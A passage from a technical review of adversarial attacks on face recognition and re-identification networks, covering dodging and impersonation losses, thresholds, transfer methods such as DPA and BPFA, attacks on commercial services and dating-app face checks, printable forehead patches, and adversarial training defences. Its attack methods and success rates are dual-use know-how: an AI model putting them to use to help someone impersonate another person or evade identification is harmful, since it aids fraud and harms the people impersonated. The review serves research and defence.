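A patch attack can change a small area of an image by any amount, so its results aren't comparable with those of attacks with a budget of 8/255. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (Claudel, Guo and Xing, 2026) trained a patch generator against OSNet, a small network designed for re-identification, and tested it on a ResNet-50 by digitally pasting the patches into images. The patch lowered the ResNet-50's mAP from 72% to 0.4%, while a random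 patch lowered it only to 68%, so covering part of the person explains very little of the effect.

This is nearly complete transfer to another architecture, but both networks were trained on Market-1501, and the patch was conspicuous. Its size also mattered. In one test, mAP was 60% with a patch a third as large, instead of 0.3%. When Claudel and colleagues used an image generator to make the patch look natural, it still worked on OSNet, cutting mAP from 90% to 5%. On the ResNet-50, mAP fell only to 43%, and the system put a correct image first for 87% of queries, compared with 97% without a patch.

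## Dodging and impersonation as different tests of a face matcher

A face matcher either accepts or rejects each comparison, whereas a product in a retrieval ranking can drop by a few places or many. In dodging, the attacker tries to make the matcher reject them when it compares them with their own enrolled photograph, the one the system has stored under their name. In impersonation, the attacker tries to make the matcher accept them when it compares them with the target's enrolled photograph.

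Let e(x) be the embedding of photograph x scaled to length one, and let s(a, b) = e(a)·e(b) be the cosine similarity of two photographs. The matcher accepts a pair if the similarity reaches a threshold τ. For an altered photograph x̃, the attacker's enrolled photograph p and the target's photograph t,

dodging succeeds if s(x̃, p) < τ

impersonation succeeds if s(x̃, t) ≥ τ.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, turn both goals into losses that the attacker minimizes within a perturbation budget:

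L(dodge) = −‖e(x̃) − e(p)‖² = 2s(x̃, p) − 2

L(imp) = ‖e(x̃) − e(t)‖² = 2 − 2s(x̃, t).

Some papers leave out the scaling, including *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (Khedr, Xiong and He, 2023). If a network's raw embeddings vary in length, an attacker can then increase the distance by stretching the embedding without changing the cosine.

The choice of p also differs between papers. Zhou, Ling and colleagues use the attacker's own unaltered photograph, so the similarity starts at 1. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of 15 ordinary face networks, uses a second photograph of the same person. The similarity then starts lower, so the attacker has to reduce it by less.

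### Where the threshold comes from

An operator usually sets the threshold to get a target false match rate, the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly accepts. To get a rate of 0.001 using 10,000 such pairs, the operator sorts their similarities and puts the threshold just below the tenth highest. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate, but it also makes impersonation harder and dodging easier, because any two images must be more similar to match.

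Attack papers set their thresholds differently. *DiffAttack* (2026) uses a false match rate of 0.01, ten times looser than the 0.001 in Nazari, Branco and Jourdan's *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023). Nazari and colleagues estimated their threshold from 1,100 mismatched pairs, so it depends on about one false match. Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each network the best accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of 13,233 photographs.

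The published thresholds also need converting to a common measure before they can be compared. Yang and colleagues' threshold of 1.159 for FaceNet is a squared distance, equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.42. Nazari and colleagues' threshold of 1.055, also for a FaceNet model, is an unsquared distance, equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.44.

A face matcher with a loose threshold will match some strangers even without an attack. *Adv-TGD* (2026) reports that between 0.8% and 13.6% of unaltered photographs matched their targets, depending on the network and dataset. If 13.6% match without an attack, an impersonation rate of 15% would be little evidence that the attack worked.

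### One photograph at several thresholds

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph until it has a similarity of 0.45 to the person it shows and 0.33 to the target. At a threshold of 0.30, the matcher accepts it as either person, so the impersonation succeeds but the dodge fails. A second altered photograph has a similarity of 0.22 to the person it shows and 0.18 to the target. It dodges at the same threshold but doesn't impersonate.

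| Threshold | First photograph (0.45 and 0.33) | Second photograph (0.22 and 0.18) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Impersonates only | Neither |
| 0.30 | Impersonates only | Dodges only |
| 0.40 | Neither | Dodges only |
| 0.50 | Dodges only | Dodges only |

Neither photograph does both at any threshold, since that would require it to be more similar to the target than to its owner.

### Which goal should transfer more easily

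Researchers generally expect dodging to be easier than impersonation. Yang and colleagues call impersonation the harder goal, and *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) allows 50,000 queries for impersonation but only 10,000 for dodging. The geometric argument is the same as for demoting and promoting gallery images. Moving an embedding in a somewhat wrong direction may still take it away from the face's owner, but probably won't take it to the target.

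This argument leaves out how far the embedding has to move, which depends on the threshold. Suppose the embeddings of two photographs of the attacker have a cosine similarity of 0.65, which is an angle of 49.5 degrees, and the embeddings of the attacker and an unrelated target are 90 degrees apart. A threshold of 0.30 corresponds to 72.5 degrees, so the impersonator has to turn the embedding 17.5 degrees towards the target, while the dodger has to turn it at least 23 degrees away from the enrolled photograph. With a threshold of 0.50, or 60 degrees, impersonation takes 30 degrees and dodging only 10.5.

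Those are the shortest routes. If the dodger's embedding turns in a direction perpendicular to the embeddings of both photographs, it has to turn about 62 degrees to bring the similarity below 0.30. Many directions reduce similarity to an identity, but most reduce it slowly.

Yang and colleagues searched for the smallest white-box perturbation budget that achieved each goal, and found that impersonation needed less than dodging on 14 of 15 networks, contrary to the expectation that dodging is easier. With an iterative gradient attack on their ResNet50, the median was 1.05 brightness steps for impersonation and 1.59 for dodging. FaceNet was the exception, at 1.31 for impersonation and 1.17 for dodging. Its stricter threshold, 0.42 compared with 0.19 for the ResNet50, may be part of the reason. The way each network spaces out its identities must matter too, because impersonation was still easier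 on AM-IR, which had an even higher threshold of 0.46.

The difficulty of each test also depends on the choice of faces. If the attacker already resembles the target, with a similarity of 0.20 instead of zero, impersonation at a threshold of 0.30 requires rotating the embedding by only 6 degrees. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) restricts one comparison to untargeted attacks because the starting image affects the success of targeted ones. Papers also commonly test the two goals on different pairs. *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge* (2022), for example, uses 3,000 LFW pairs of the same person for dodging and 3,000 pairs of different people for impersonation. A gap between the two success rates therefore partly reflects how hard each set of pairs was.

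Finally, a system may hold several photographs of each person and accept a match with any of them. At a threshold of 0.30, an altered face with similarities of 0.22, 0.28 and 0.35 to its owner's three photographs fails to dodge, because the third still matches. The same similarities to a target's photographs would be enough to impersonate the target. Extra photographs therefore make impersonation easier and dodging harder, though perhaps not by much, because a good network gives photographs of one person similar embeddings.

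### Impersonating without dodging

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *PPR*, tested whether an altered face that matches the target also stops matching its original owner. The final version of the paper is titled *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* and calls the method Adv-Pruning. They altered LFW faces using only the impersonation loss, with a perturbation budget of 10/255 and MobileFace, a small network, as the surrogate. The thresholds gave a false match rate of 0.001.

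The next table splits the results into four outcomes, calculated from the paper's success rates. The attack is DI, which randomly transforms the image at each step to improve transfer.

| Attacked model | Both | Impersonates only | Dodges only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFace (white-box) | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| FaceNet | 8.0% | 24.9% | 10.2% | 56.9% |
| IR152 | 0.8% | 17.6% | 1.4% | 80.2% |

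On the surrogate, almost every altered face achieved both dodging and impersonation. On the other two networks, most of the faces that passed as the target still matched the attacker. Across seven attacks, the share was 96% to 99% on IR152 and 76% to 97% on FaceNet. Some faces on FaceNet dodged without impersonating, so success at either goal doesn't imply success at the other.

The paper explains that each network has two boundaries between the attacker and the target. An altered face crosses the first when it begins to match the target, and the second when it stops matching the attacker. With a threshold of 0.30 and unrelated people, these boundaries are at 17.5 and 72.5 degrees. An attack can move the face past both on the surrogate, but the face moves less on an unseen network and often ends up between them.

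The second boundary is so far away partly because the dodging test compares the altered face with the same photograph the attacker altered. A real system would normally store a different photograph of the attacker, which would be less similar from the start. The figures therefore probably overstate how often such a system would still recognize the attacker.

To achieve both goals, Zhou, Ling and colleagues compute the perturbation in three stages:

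1. In the priming stage, the attacker minimizes λL(imp) + L(dodge), where λ sets the weight of impersonation.
2. In the pruning stage, the attacker sorts the changes to the pixel values by size and resets the smallest ones, for example 20% of them, to zero.
3. In the restoration stage, the attacker computes new changes at the reset positions only, using the same loss with a smaller λ, so that they mainly serve dodging.

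Pruning makes room for the dodging changes while keeping the larger changes that matter most for impersonation. An ablation on LFW, again with DI and MobileFace, compares the stages. The impersonation rate is averaged over the two unseen networks.

| Method | Dodging, IR152 | Dodging, FaceNet | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation loss only | 2.2% | 18.2% | 25.6% |
| Both losses (priming) | 3.9% | 26.5% | 26.0% |
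| Both losses, then fine-tuning | 3.4% | 23.2% | 25.8% |
| Priming, then 20% reset at random | 0.6% | 4.4% | 15.1% |
| Priming, then smallest 20% reset | 3.4% | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| All three stages | 6.8% | 35.5% | 25.9% |

Resetting the smallest changes did little harm, whereas resetting random ones eliminated most of the dodging. The full method nearly doubled the dodging rate on FaceNet compared with the impersonation loss alone, and impersonation hardly changed. But about half of that gain came from adding the dodging loss. Another way of combining the two losses, which the paper calls DA, reached a dodging rate of 35.6% on FaceNet without pruning, with a higher impersonation rate of 37.4%. Pruning raised DA's dodging rate to 44.9%, so it seems to help, though how the attacker balances the losses matters at least as much.

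The ablation reports dodging and impersonation separately, so it doesn't show the share of faces for which both succeeded at once, which a criminal using someone else's identity would need. On IR152, that share is at most 6.8%, because dodging succeeded for only 6.8% of the faces.

### Searching a gallery instead of checking one identity

If a one-to-many identification system applies a threshold, dodging requires every enrolled photograph of the attacker to score below it. If the system has no threshold and returns the nearest person, the attacker only needs someone else to rank first. If a human reviews a list of candidates, all the attacker's photographs have to drop off the list.

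Impersonation is harder in a search because the target has to match the photograph more closely than everyone else in the gallery, including the attacker if the attacker is enrolled. The first photograph in the worked example passes a one-to-one check as the target with a similarity of 0.33, but a search would return its enrolled owner, at 0.45. Even if the owner isn't enrolled, a stranger might score higher than the target. At a false match rate of 0.001, a gallery of 10,000 strangers contains about ten who exceed the threshold by chance.

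Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, measured dodging and impersonation in both settings. Their attack queries the attacked model instead of relying on transfer, and gradually shrinks the perturbation while keeping the attack successful. The gallery held one photograph of each of 500 people, including the attacker, and the system returned the nearest match without a threshold. The table gives the average squared change per pixel value after 100,000 queries, in millionths of the squared pixel range. Ten millionths corresponds to a typical change of about 0.8 brightness steps.

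| Attacked model | Dodging, one-to-one | Dodging, gallery | Impersonation, one-to-one | Impersonation, gallery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 13 | 9.9 | 12 | 23 |
| CosFace | 11 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 15 |
| ArcFace | 16 | 16 | 12 | 26 |

On all three networks, impersonation took less change than dodging in one-to-one checks but more in the gallery. This is probably because the gallery included the attacker's own photograph, so an impersonator's image also had to match the target more closely than it matched that photograph. Dodging got no harder, because it succeeded if any of the 499 other people ranked first. The results might differ with several photographs of each person or a strict threshold.

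Nazari and colleagues generalize dodging and impersonation to sets of people. They let the attacker list photographs to match and photographs to avoid, and submit several altered versions of one face. They mention a lawyer whom a company allegedly used face recognition to keep out of its venues because the lawyer's firm was suing it. The lawyer would need to avoid matching their own photograph and those of colleagues whom the company might have banned.

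Matching any identity is much easier for an attacker than matching a particular person. Nazari and colleagues, who had full access to a FaceNet model, made nine altered versions of a single face that a casual observer would find nearly identical. Together, the nine images matched 57% to 58.5% of the identities in the test database.

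## Measured transfer between face recognition models

A perturbation that always fools the surrogate model it was made on can fail on most other face networks. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Beneficial Perturbation*, using FaceNet, MobileFace, IR152 and IRSE50. The last two are ResNets with 152 and 50 layers, and IRSE50 has extra layers that reweight its channels. They altered 1,000 LFW photographs with a plain impersonation attack, which uses gradient steps to move each photograph's embedding closer to the target's. The maximum perturbation was 10/255, and the match thresholds gave a false match rate of 0.001.

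Every altered photograph matched its target on the surrogate, but the success rate on the other networks averaged 21.5%. Much of that average came from MobileFace and IRSE50. Perturbations from MobileFace worked on IRSE50 65% of the time, and those from IRSE50 worked on MobileFace 74% of the time. The other ten pairings averaged only 12%. IRSE50's design is closer to IR152's than to MobileFace's, but perturbations from IR152 worked on it only 29% of the time. Similar training may therefore explain the high transfer between MobileFace and IRSE50 better than similar design does.

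### Changing one thing at a time

Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, used the same goal, budget and false match rate. They paired each of 100 source photographs with each of 100 target photographs, giving 10,000 impersonation attempts for each pair of networks. The networks in each pair differed only in their training photographs, training loss or architecture. The table gives the average success rate over twelve pairs. Random dropping is the paper's own method, DFANet.

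| Difference between surrogate and attacked model | Plain attack | With random dropping | With momentum and random transformations | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 28% | 63% | 79% | 88% |
| Training loss | 24% | 64% | 86% | 91% |
| Architecture | 19% | 48% | 82% | 89% |

On average, switching to a new architecture reduced the success of the plain attack most and made little difference to the strongest one, but results varied widely between pairs of architectures. With the plain attack, perturbations from MobileNet, a small network for phones, worked on an Inception-ResNet 4% of the time. Using all three additions raised this to 65%, still the lowest rate for any pair of architectures.

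The training losses included CosFace and ArcFace, which both require an extra margin between different people. CosFace applies the margin to the cosine, and ArcFace applies it to the angle. The plain attack succeeded 32% of the time when transferred from a CosFace network to an ArcFace network, and 17% in the other direction. The strongest attack succeeded 96% of the time in both directions.

The surrogate trained on VGGFace2 worked best. With it, the plain attack succeeded against the other three networks 32% to 66% of the time, compared with 5% to 11% for the surrogate trained on WebFace. But the target photographs also came from VGGFace2, so that surrogate may already have learned to recognize the people the attacker wanted to imitate. Results from an attack on class scores are consistent with this explanation, with success rates of 16% to 32% from the VGGFace2 network and at most 2% from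 the WebFace one. Across all twelve pairings, the class-score attack averaged 11%, compared with 28% for the attack on embeddings.

### Dropping surrogate features at random

DFANet changes the surrogate slightly at every step by setting a new random selection of its convolutional layers' outputs to zero, about a tenth of them in a ResNet-50. The attacker computes the gradient through the remaining outputs. Over as many as 1,500 steps, the perturbation has to work on many versions of the surrogate, so it can't rely on a few of the surrogate's features. If the attacker zeroes too many outputs, the surrogate can no longer recognize faces and its gradients become useless.

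Zhong and Deng also tracked the distance between the altered face and the target. Compared with the plain attack, random dropping made this distance larger on the surrogate but smaller on three other networks, so the attack transferred better despite fitting the surrogate less closely.

Random dropping added 29 to 40 percentage points to the plain attack, but only 5 to 10 points to an attack that already used momentum and randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled the image. All these methods make the perturbation less likely to overfit to one network, so their benefits overlap.

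The gain from dropping was also much smaller in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Diverse Parameters* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2024). With MobileFace as the surrogate, dropping raised the plain attack's success on LFW from 5.3% to 7.0% against IR152 and from 7.5% to 11.9% against FaceNet. These networks probably differ in several ways, unlike those in Zhong and Deng's comparisons.

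### Making the surrogate resist

Zhou, Ling and colleagues' method, BPFA, also changes the surrogate's intermediate features, but it does so deliberately and against the attacker's goal. The "beneficial" perturbation in its title benefits the network. If ω is a grid of activations inside the surrogate and L is the loss the attacker wants to lower, each step replaces ω with

ω + η · sign(∇L),

where η is a small constant and the gradient is taken with respect to ω. Suppose that raising one activation would move the altered face away from the target. BPFA raises it a little, and the pixel changes then have to overcome that resistance. The attacker reuses gradients from the previous step, so the method needs no extra pass through the network and less than 1% more memory.

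Reversing the sign, so that the feature changes help the attack, improved transfer much less. Attacks seem to generalize better when the surrogate is made harder to fool rather than easier.

BPFA raised the plain attack's average success over the twelve pairings from 21.5% to 33.3%. It raised the average for an attack combining momentum, random transformations and dropping only from 52.2% to 54.8%, so its benefit overlaps with theirs too. The white-box success rate stayed at 100% in both cases.

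### Training more versions of the surrogate

Zhou, Yin and colleagues' method, Diverse Parameters Augmentation (DPA), appeared at the CVPR conference in 2025. Published face networks often lack the classifying layer used in training, so the attacker can't simply resume training where the developers stopped. DPA gets around this as follows:

1. The attacker adds a new classifying layer with random weights to the published network and trains both on another face collection, BUPT-Balancedface.
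2. The attacker also trains a network with the same architecture from entirely random weights.
3. The attacker saves versions of both networks about every five passes through the data, for 35 passes. Together with the original, this gives about 17 surrogates.
4. The attacker computes one perturbation against all of them, while applying BPFA's resistance to each.

The early versions recognize faces less well than the final ones, but they add variety. With MobileFace as the starting network, the plain attack succeeded against FaceNet 7.5% of the time. Using only the original network and the final versions raised this to 33.6%, adding the intermediate versions raised it to 67.9%, and adding BPFA's resistance raised it to 90.8%. Against IR152, the same four attacks succeeded 5.3%, 20.3%, 35.9% and 67.7% of the time.

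The next table gives impersonation rates with a budget of 10/255 and a false match rate of 0.001. For each pairing, the third column shows the best result from eight earlier attacks on LFW. CelebA-HQ is a collection of high-quality celebrity photographs.

| Surrogate | Attacked model | Best earlier attack, LFW | DPA, LFW | DPA, CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFace | FaceNet | 32.9% | 90.8% | 83.5% |
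| MobileFace | IR152 | 18.4% | 67.7% | 59.6% |
| MobileFace | IRSE50 | 97.3% | 98.2% | 97.2% |
| IR152 | FaceNet | 26.3% | 90.3% | 82.4% |
| IR152 | MobileFace | 24.0% | 96.4% | 95.1% |
| IR152 | IRSE50 | 55.0% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| IRSE50 | FaceNet | 47.5% | 89.8% | 81.7% |
| IRSE50 | MobileFace | 98.2% | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| IRSE50 | IR152 | 59.9% | 74.4% | 68.9% |
| FaceNet | MobileFace | 30.8% | 56.9% | 58.7% |
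| FaceNet | IRSE50 | 44.8% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
| FaceNet | IR152 | 29.1% | 42.6% | 35.5% |

DPA averaged an 81% success rate on LFW, so the older rates seem a poor guide to what an attacker can now do. FaceNet was the weakest surrogate and IR152 the most resistant attacked model, but attacks from FaceNet on IR152 still succeeded more than a third of the time on both datasets.

The comparison favors DPA in two ways. First, the eight earlier attacks were run separately, although Zhou, Ling and colleagues' full combination had already averaged 55% on the same four networks. With IRSE50 as the surrogate and IR152 as the target, that combination reached 71.5%, only 3 points below DPA. Second, the earlier attacks each used a single surrogate and no additional training photographs. In person re-identification, extra surrogates and datasets accounted for most of one attack's gain, and the same could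 be true of DPA.

### Both goals on the same networks

Zhou, Ling and colleagues also tested dodging on LFW, with FaceNet as the surrogate. The table compares the two goals for the combination of momentum, random transformations and dropping, with and without BPFA.

| Attacked model | Impersonation | Impersonation with BPFA | Dodging | Dodging with BPFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFace | 30.7% | 31.8% | 45.8% | 51.6% |
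| IRSE50 | 47.9% | 52.5% | 29.2% | 40.1% |
| IR152 | 34.5% | 38.5% | 41.6% | 57.1% |

Dodging transferred better than impersonation to MobileFace and IR152, but worse to IRSE50. However, the false match rate was 0.001 for impersonation and 0.01 for dodging. At a common threshold, dodging would have looked easier, perhaps even on IRSE50.

BPFA improved dodging by 6 to 16 points but impersonation by only 1 to 5, so a method's gain on one goal is a poor predictor of its gain on the other.

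### Faces generated from the target's embedding

An attacker can generate a new face to match a chosen identity instead of altering a photograph. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* does this with an inverse model, a generator that turns an embedding back into a face. The attacker wants a face that matches the target but looks like someone else, for example a man's face that matches a woman. Inverting the target's own embedding would not achieve this, because the resulting face would resemble the target.

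The attacker collects the embeddings of many men and finds the 100 main directions in which they vary. The attacker then projects the woman's embedding onto the space those directions span, which gives the nearest point in that space. The inverse model turns that point into a face, which should look male but still match the target.

This works because the projection usually stays close enough to the original. For a random vector of d numbers and a space of k directions, the squared cosine similarity between the vector and its projection averages k/d. With 100 directions and 512 numbers, the typical similarity is

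√(100/512) = 0.44.

According to the paper, the usual thresholds are similarities of about 0.34 or less, so the generated face should pass. But the calculation applies only to the surrogate's embedding space, and another network may map the same face to a different point.

More recent attacks use a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in steps, to search for an adversarial face. *Adv-TGD* guides the generator with text, uses the gradients of three face networks and tests the result on a fourth. *DiffAttack* reports much higher black-box success than attacks based on noise, makeup or edited attributes, particularly on IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace, at a false match rate of 0.01. These attacks can change a face in ways that a budget of 10/255 would not allow, so their success rates aren't directly comparable with DPA's.

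*StyleAT* (2026) tested whether an attack that fits its surrogate very well transfers badly. It scored transfer as the average ratio of black-box to white-box success across seven networks, so an attack that scores 1 works as well on unseen networks as on its surrogate. Running the generative attack DiffPrivate for more iterations did not lower its score. By the same measure, Zhou, Ling and colleagues' plain attack scores about 0.22, and their full combination scores 0.55.

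### Commercial services

Zhong and Deng attacked Face++, a commercial service that returns a similarity score and suggested thresholds. They used three surrogates trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity photos. The strongest attack succeeded 88.4% of the time at the threshold for a false match rate of one in a thousand, 81.7% at one in ten thousand and 73.7% at one in a hundred thousand. Random dropping added about 5 percentage points to the success rate at each threshold.

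They also altered 4,069 LFW photographs, using their own private networks and no feedback from the services. In the standard LFW test, a system decides whether each of 6,000 pairs of photographs shows one person or two. Half the pairs are genuine matches, so guessing gives 50%. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 69.3% for Amazon, from 98.1% to 70.9% for Microsoft, from 97.7% to 72.1% for Baidu and from 97.0% to 73.9% for Face++. These figures combine dodging and impersonation, and the services may have changed in the years since.

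*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* gives impersonation rates for Amazon's CompareFaces in 2025. The service returns a confidence score. Its default threshold is 0.8, and the recommended threshold for law enforcement is 0.99. FairFace is a demographically balanced face dataset. An attempt counts as a success only if the generated face also shows the chosen attribute.

| Target photographs | Generated face | Transfer, 0.8 | Transfer, 0.99 | With score queries, 0.8 | With score queries, 0.99 |
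|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Male | 48.0% | 7.1% | 91.5% | 6.0% |
| LFW | Female | 23.8% | 2.3% | 86.5% | 4.5% |
| FairFace | Male | 0.01% | 0% | 93.9% | 13.7% |
| FairFace | Female | 0% | 0% | 91.0% | 12.3% |

The paper's headline figure of over 93% depends on querying Amazon, so it is not a transfer rate. The attacker asks Amazon to compare the target with 100 prepared faces and uses the scores to work out where the target lies among them. The attacker also has to compare the prepared faces with each other beforehand, which takes up to 10,000 comparisons, but the results can be reused for every later target.

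On CelebA-HQ, transfer alone succeeded for 22% to 63% of targets at the default threshold, depending on the attribute. A recent diffusion-based attack succeeded for 30%. Score queries raised the success rate of transfer to between 92% and 99%. At the stricter threshold, the success rate of transfer alone fell to between 1% and 7%.

The same method that had near-zero results on FairFace did reasonably well on LFW. An ordinary dodging attack in the same paper showed a similar gap. At the larger of two budgets, it succeeded on 99.8% of faces from both collections when the attacker had the network's weights. On another network, it succeeded on 87.6% of LFW faces and 5.3% of FairFace faces. The paper suggests that networks trained on unbalanced collections handle unfamiliar kinds of face inconsistently. If so, tests on LFW and CelebA-HQ may overstate how well attacks transfer for the general public.

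The researchers also used generated faces as profile pictures on dating apps, then tried to pass the live face check with their own faces. They succeeded on Bumble and Badoo, and partly on Tinder. They had built the pictures using scores from Amazon's service, which Bumble and Badoo are known to use, so the successes on those two apps are weak evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar network.

### Cropping, resizing and compression

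A face recognition system has to find the face in a photograph, crop it, align it and resize it before the network computes an embedding. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the attacker knows the network but not these steps. The study used the same ArcFace network for the attacker and the target, and varied the face detector and the resizing method. It did not vary alignment because the photographs were already aligned.

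The test used three dodging attacks on 3,000 CelebA-HQ photographs of 300 people, with a false match rate of 0.05. The table gives results for LowKey with a budget of 8/255. LowKey is an attack designed to protect people's photographs from face recognition. Rows show the attacker's detector, and columns show the system's detector.

| Attacker's detector | MTCNN | RetinaFace | Dlib | OpenCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
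| MTCNN | 100% | 99% | 96% | 66% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| Dlib | 53% | 48% | 100% | 23% |
| Centerface | 58% | 53% | 80% | 22% |

A different crop could reduce the attack's success from 100% to 22% even when the network stayed the same. MTCNN and RetinaFace crop faces similarly, and attacks transferred easily between them. But overlap between crops explained only part of the loss. When the attacker used Centerface, overlap accounted for about 15% of the variation in how much the attack weakened.

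These figures depend on the loose threshold. When the attacker and the system both used MTCNN, the altered photograph had an average similarity of −0.58 to its original. When the system used Dlib instead, the average rose to 0.56, but 96% of the attacks still succeeded at that system's threshold. An impersonation attack probably has less room for error.

The resizing method made very little difference, except that one attack failed when the attacker used the crudest method to compute it, regardless of which method the system used. All four methods shrink the same crop to the same size, so this result doesn't contradict the landmark search finding that shrinking an image to an unexpected size weakens an attack.

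Croft and colleagues then computed each perturbation over five randomly chosen detectors and four random resizings. Against a system using OpenCV's detector, LowKey's success rose from 66% to 90%. The five detectors came from a pool that included the tested ones, so the improvement may be smaller against a detector the attacker has never tried.

The perturbation can also disturb the face detector. In the main tests, the researchers kept the original crop after altering the photograph. When they let MTCNN find the face again, the crop shifted slightly and LowKey's average similarity rose from −0.58 to −0.30. The main results therefore somewhat overstate how well the attacks would work in a complete system.

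Compression and blur remove some of the fine detail that perturbations rely on. Zhong and Deng's altered photographs reduced the accuracy of one ArcFace network from 99.8% to 54.2%. Strong JPEG compression raised it to 73.9% and blurring to 78.0%, and each lowered accuracy on clean photographs by only about 0.2 points. Newer attacks may work better against these defenses. Zhou, Yin and colleagues found that DPA outperformed the earlier attacks at every compression level they tried.

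### A patch on the forehead

Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, designed a printable grey forehead patch for dodging. They started with a blank patch and repeatedly added whichever random blob most reduced the similarity scores of an ArcFace network. This took roughly 10,000 to 20,000 queries but no access to the network's weights. They then tested the patch on FaceNet, which they had not used to design it.

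When they pasted patches digitally onto LFW photographs, the dodging rates were as follows.

| Patch | ArcFace (surrogate) | FaceNet (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% |
| Optimized patch | 80.7% | 86.4% |

The optimized patch did better on FaceNet, the unseen network, than on ArcFace, its surrogate, but another person's forehead alone fooled FaceNet 68% of the time. Most of the apparent transfer may therefore come from FaceNet's sensitivity to changes in that part of the face. Adding colour lowered the patch's success rate by 11 points on ArcFace and 28 on FaceNet, so the simpler patch without colour transferred better.

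Ten people also wore the printed patch in one-minute videos, indoors and outdoors. The system misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames with ArcFace and in 92% to 99% with FaceNet. The videos show that the patch still works when it is printed and the wearer moves. But with only ten participants and without another person's forehead as a control, they don't show how much of the patch's effect on FaceNet comes from the optimized pattern.

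## Adversarial training for ranking and metric learning models

Adversarial training is among the most effective known defences for classifiers. At each step, the developer computes perturbations against the current network and trains it on the perturbed images. Embedding networks need a modified version because strong perturbations can make training collapse and the loss for one image depends on the other images in the batch.

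### Why the classifier recipe breaks down

Adversarial training for a classifier perturbs each image to raise the error on its own label. The closest equivalent for a triplet is to raise the triplet loss by moving the positive away from the query and the negative towards it. When Zhou and colleagues adapted the classifier method directly in 2020, the training loss diverged, and they suspected that the perturbations were too strong. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues described the failure as a collapse onto a single embedding, which overly hard triplets can also cause in ordinary training.

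Adversarial training can favor collapse because collapse limits the loss an attack can cause. Embeddings of length one are at most 2 apart, so with a margin of 0.2, a completely successful attack gives a loss of 0.2 + 2 − 0 = 2.2. A collapsed network has a loss of 0.2 on every triplet, and no perturbation can raise it. Collapsing therefore lowers the average loss under attack whenever that average is above 0.2.

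The other difficulty is that a triplet has no loss until the developer has chosen all three images, and altering one image changes the loss of every triplet that contains it. Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, consider three ways to handle this:

- The developer could alter the whole training set at once to raise the total loss. This is too expensive, and it prevents the developer from picking out informative triplets as training proceeds.
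- The developer could alter one image in each pair or triplet and leave the others fixed.
- The developer could train on clean images and add a penalty for how far a perturbation can move each embedding.

In their main experiments, they altered only the positive, because altered negatives can end up very close to the query and make training unstable. To save time, they computed each training perturbation in a single gradient step from a random starting point.

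The table shows recall@1 for ResNet50 networks trained with a contrastive loss. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species, and CARS contains photographs of 196 car models. In all three datasets, the test classes do not appear in the training data. The test attack takes five steps within a budget of 0.01.

| Dataset | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Adversarially trained, clean | Adversarially trained, attacked |
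|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Online Products | 71.8% | 0.7% | 66.7% | 53.6% |
| CARS | 74.0% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 35.7% |
| CUB | 59.1% | 3.9% | 58.2% | 20.3% |

On the product photographs, the adversarially trained network scores 18.2 points lower under attack than the best ordinary network does on clean images. Adversarial training accounts for 5.1 of those points and the attack for the other 13.1. The triplet loss gave weaker protection, with a score of 39.3% under attack.

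These results are encouraging for the products but much less so for the birds. The test was also fairly mild, because the attack took only five steps and pushed each image away from its nearest correct match, which is close to what the network was trained to resist. Panum and colleagues also tried phishing detection, which compares a screenshot of a website with screenshots of known brands. Their method kept 56.7% recall@1 under attack, compared with 42.8% for VisualPhishNet, an earlier network intended to be robust.

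### Training on displaced images

In 2020, Zhou and colleagues avoided collapse with embedding-shifted training, which perturbs each image in a triplet to move its embedding as far as possible from its clean position, rather than to raise the triplet loss. The method then computes the ordinary triplet loss on the perturbed images. This is meant to make the network's embeddings harder to move, and therefore make the network somewhat resistant to every ranking attack.

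On Stanford Online Products, the method reduced recall@1 on clean images from 63.1% to 46.4%, a loss of about a quarter of the correct first results, but it weakened the attacks. With ε = 0.01, a candidate attack raised a random product from 50% to 7.5% of the way down the ranking, compared with 0.0% on the ordinary network. In a gallery of 60,000, 7.5% is about 4,500th place, too low for shoppers to see. However, the product reached 0.7% with ε = 0.03 and 0.1%, or about 60th place, with ε = 0.06. Attacks that lowered products moved them to 66.4% with ε = 0.01, compared with 99.7% on the ordinary network.

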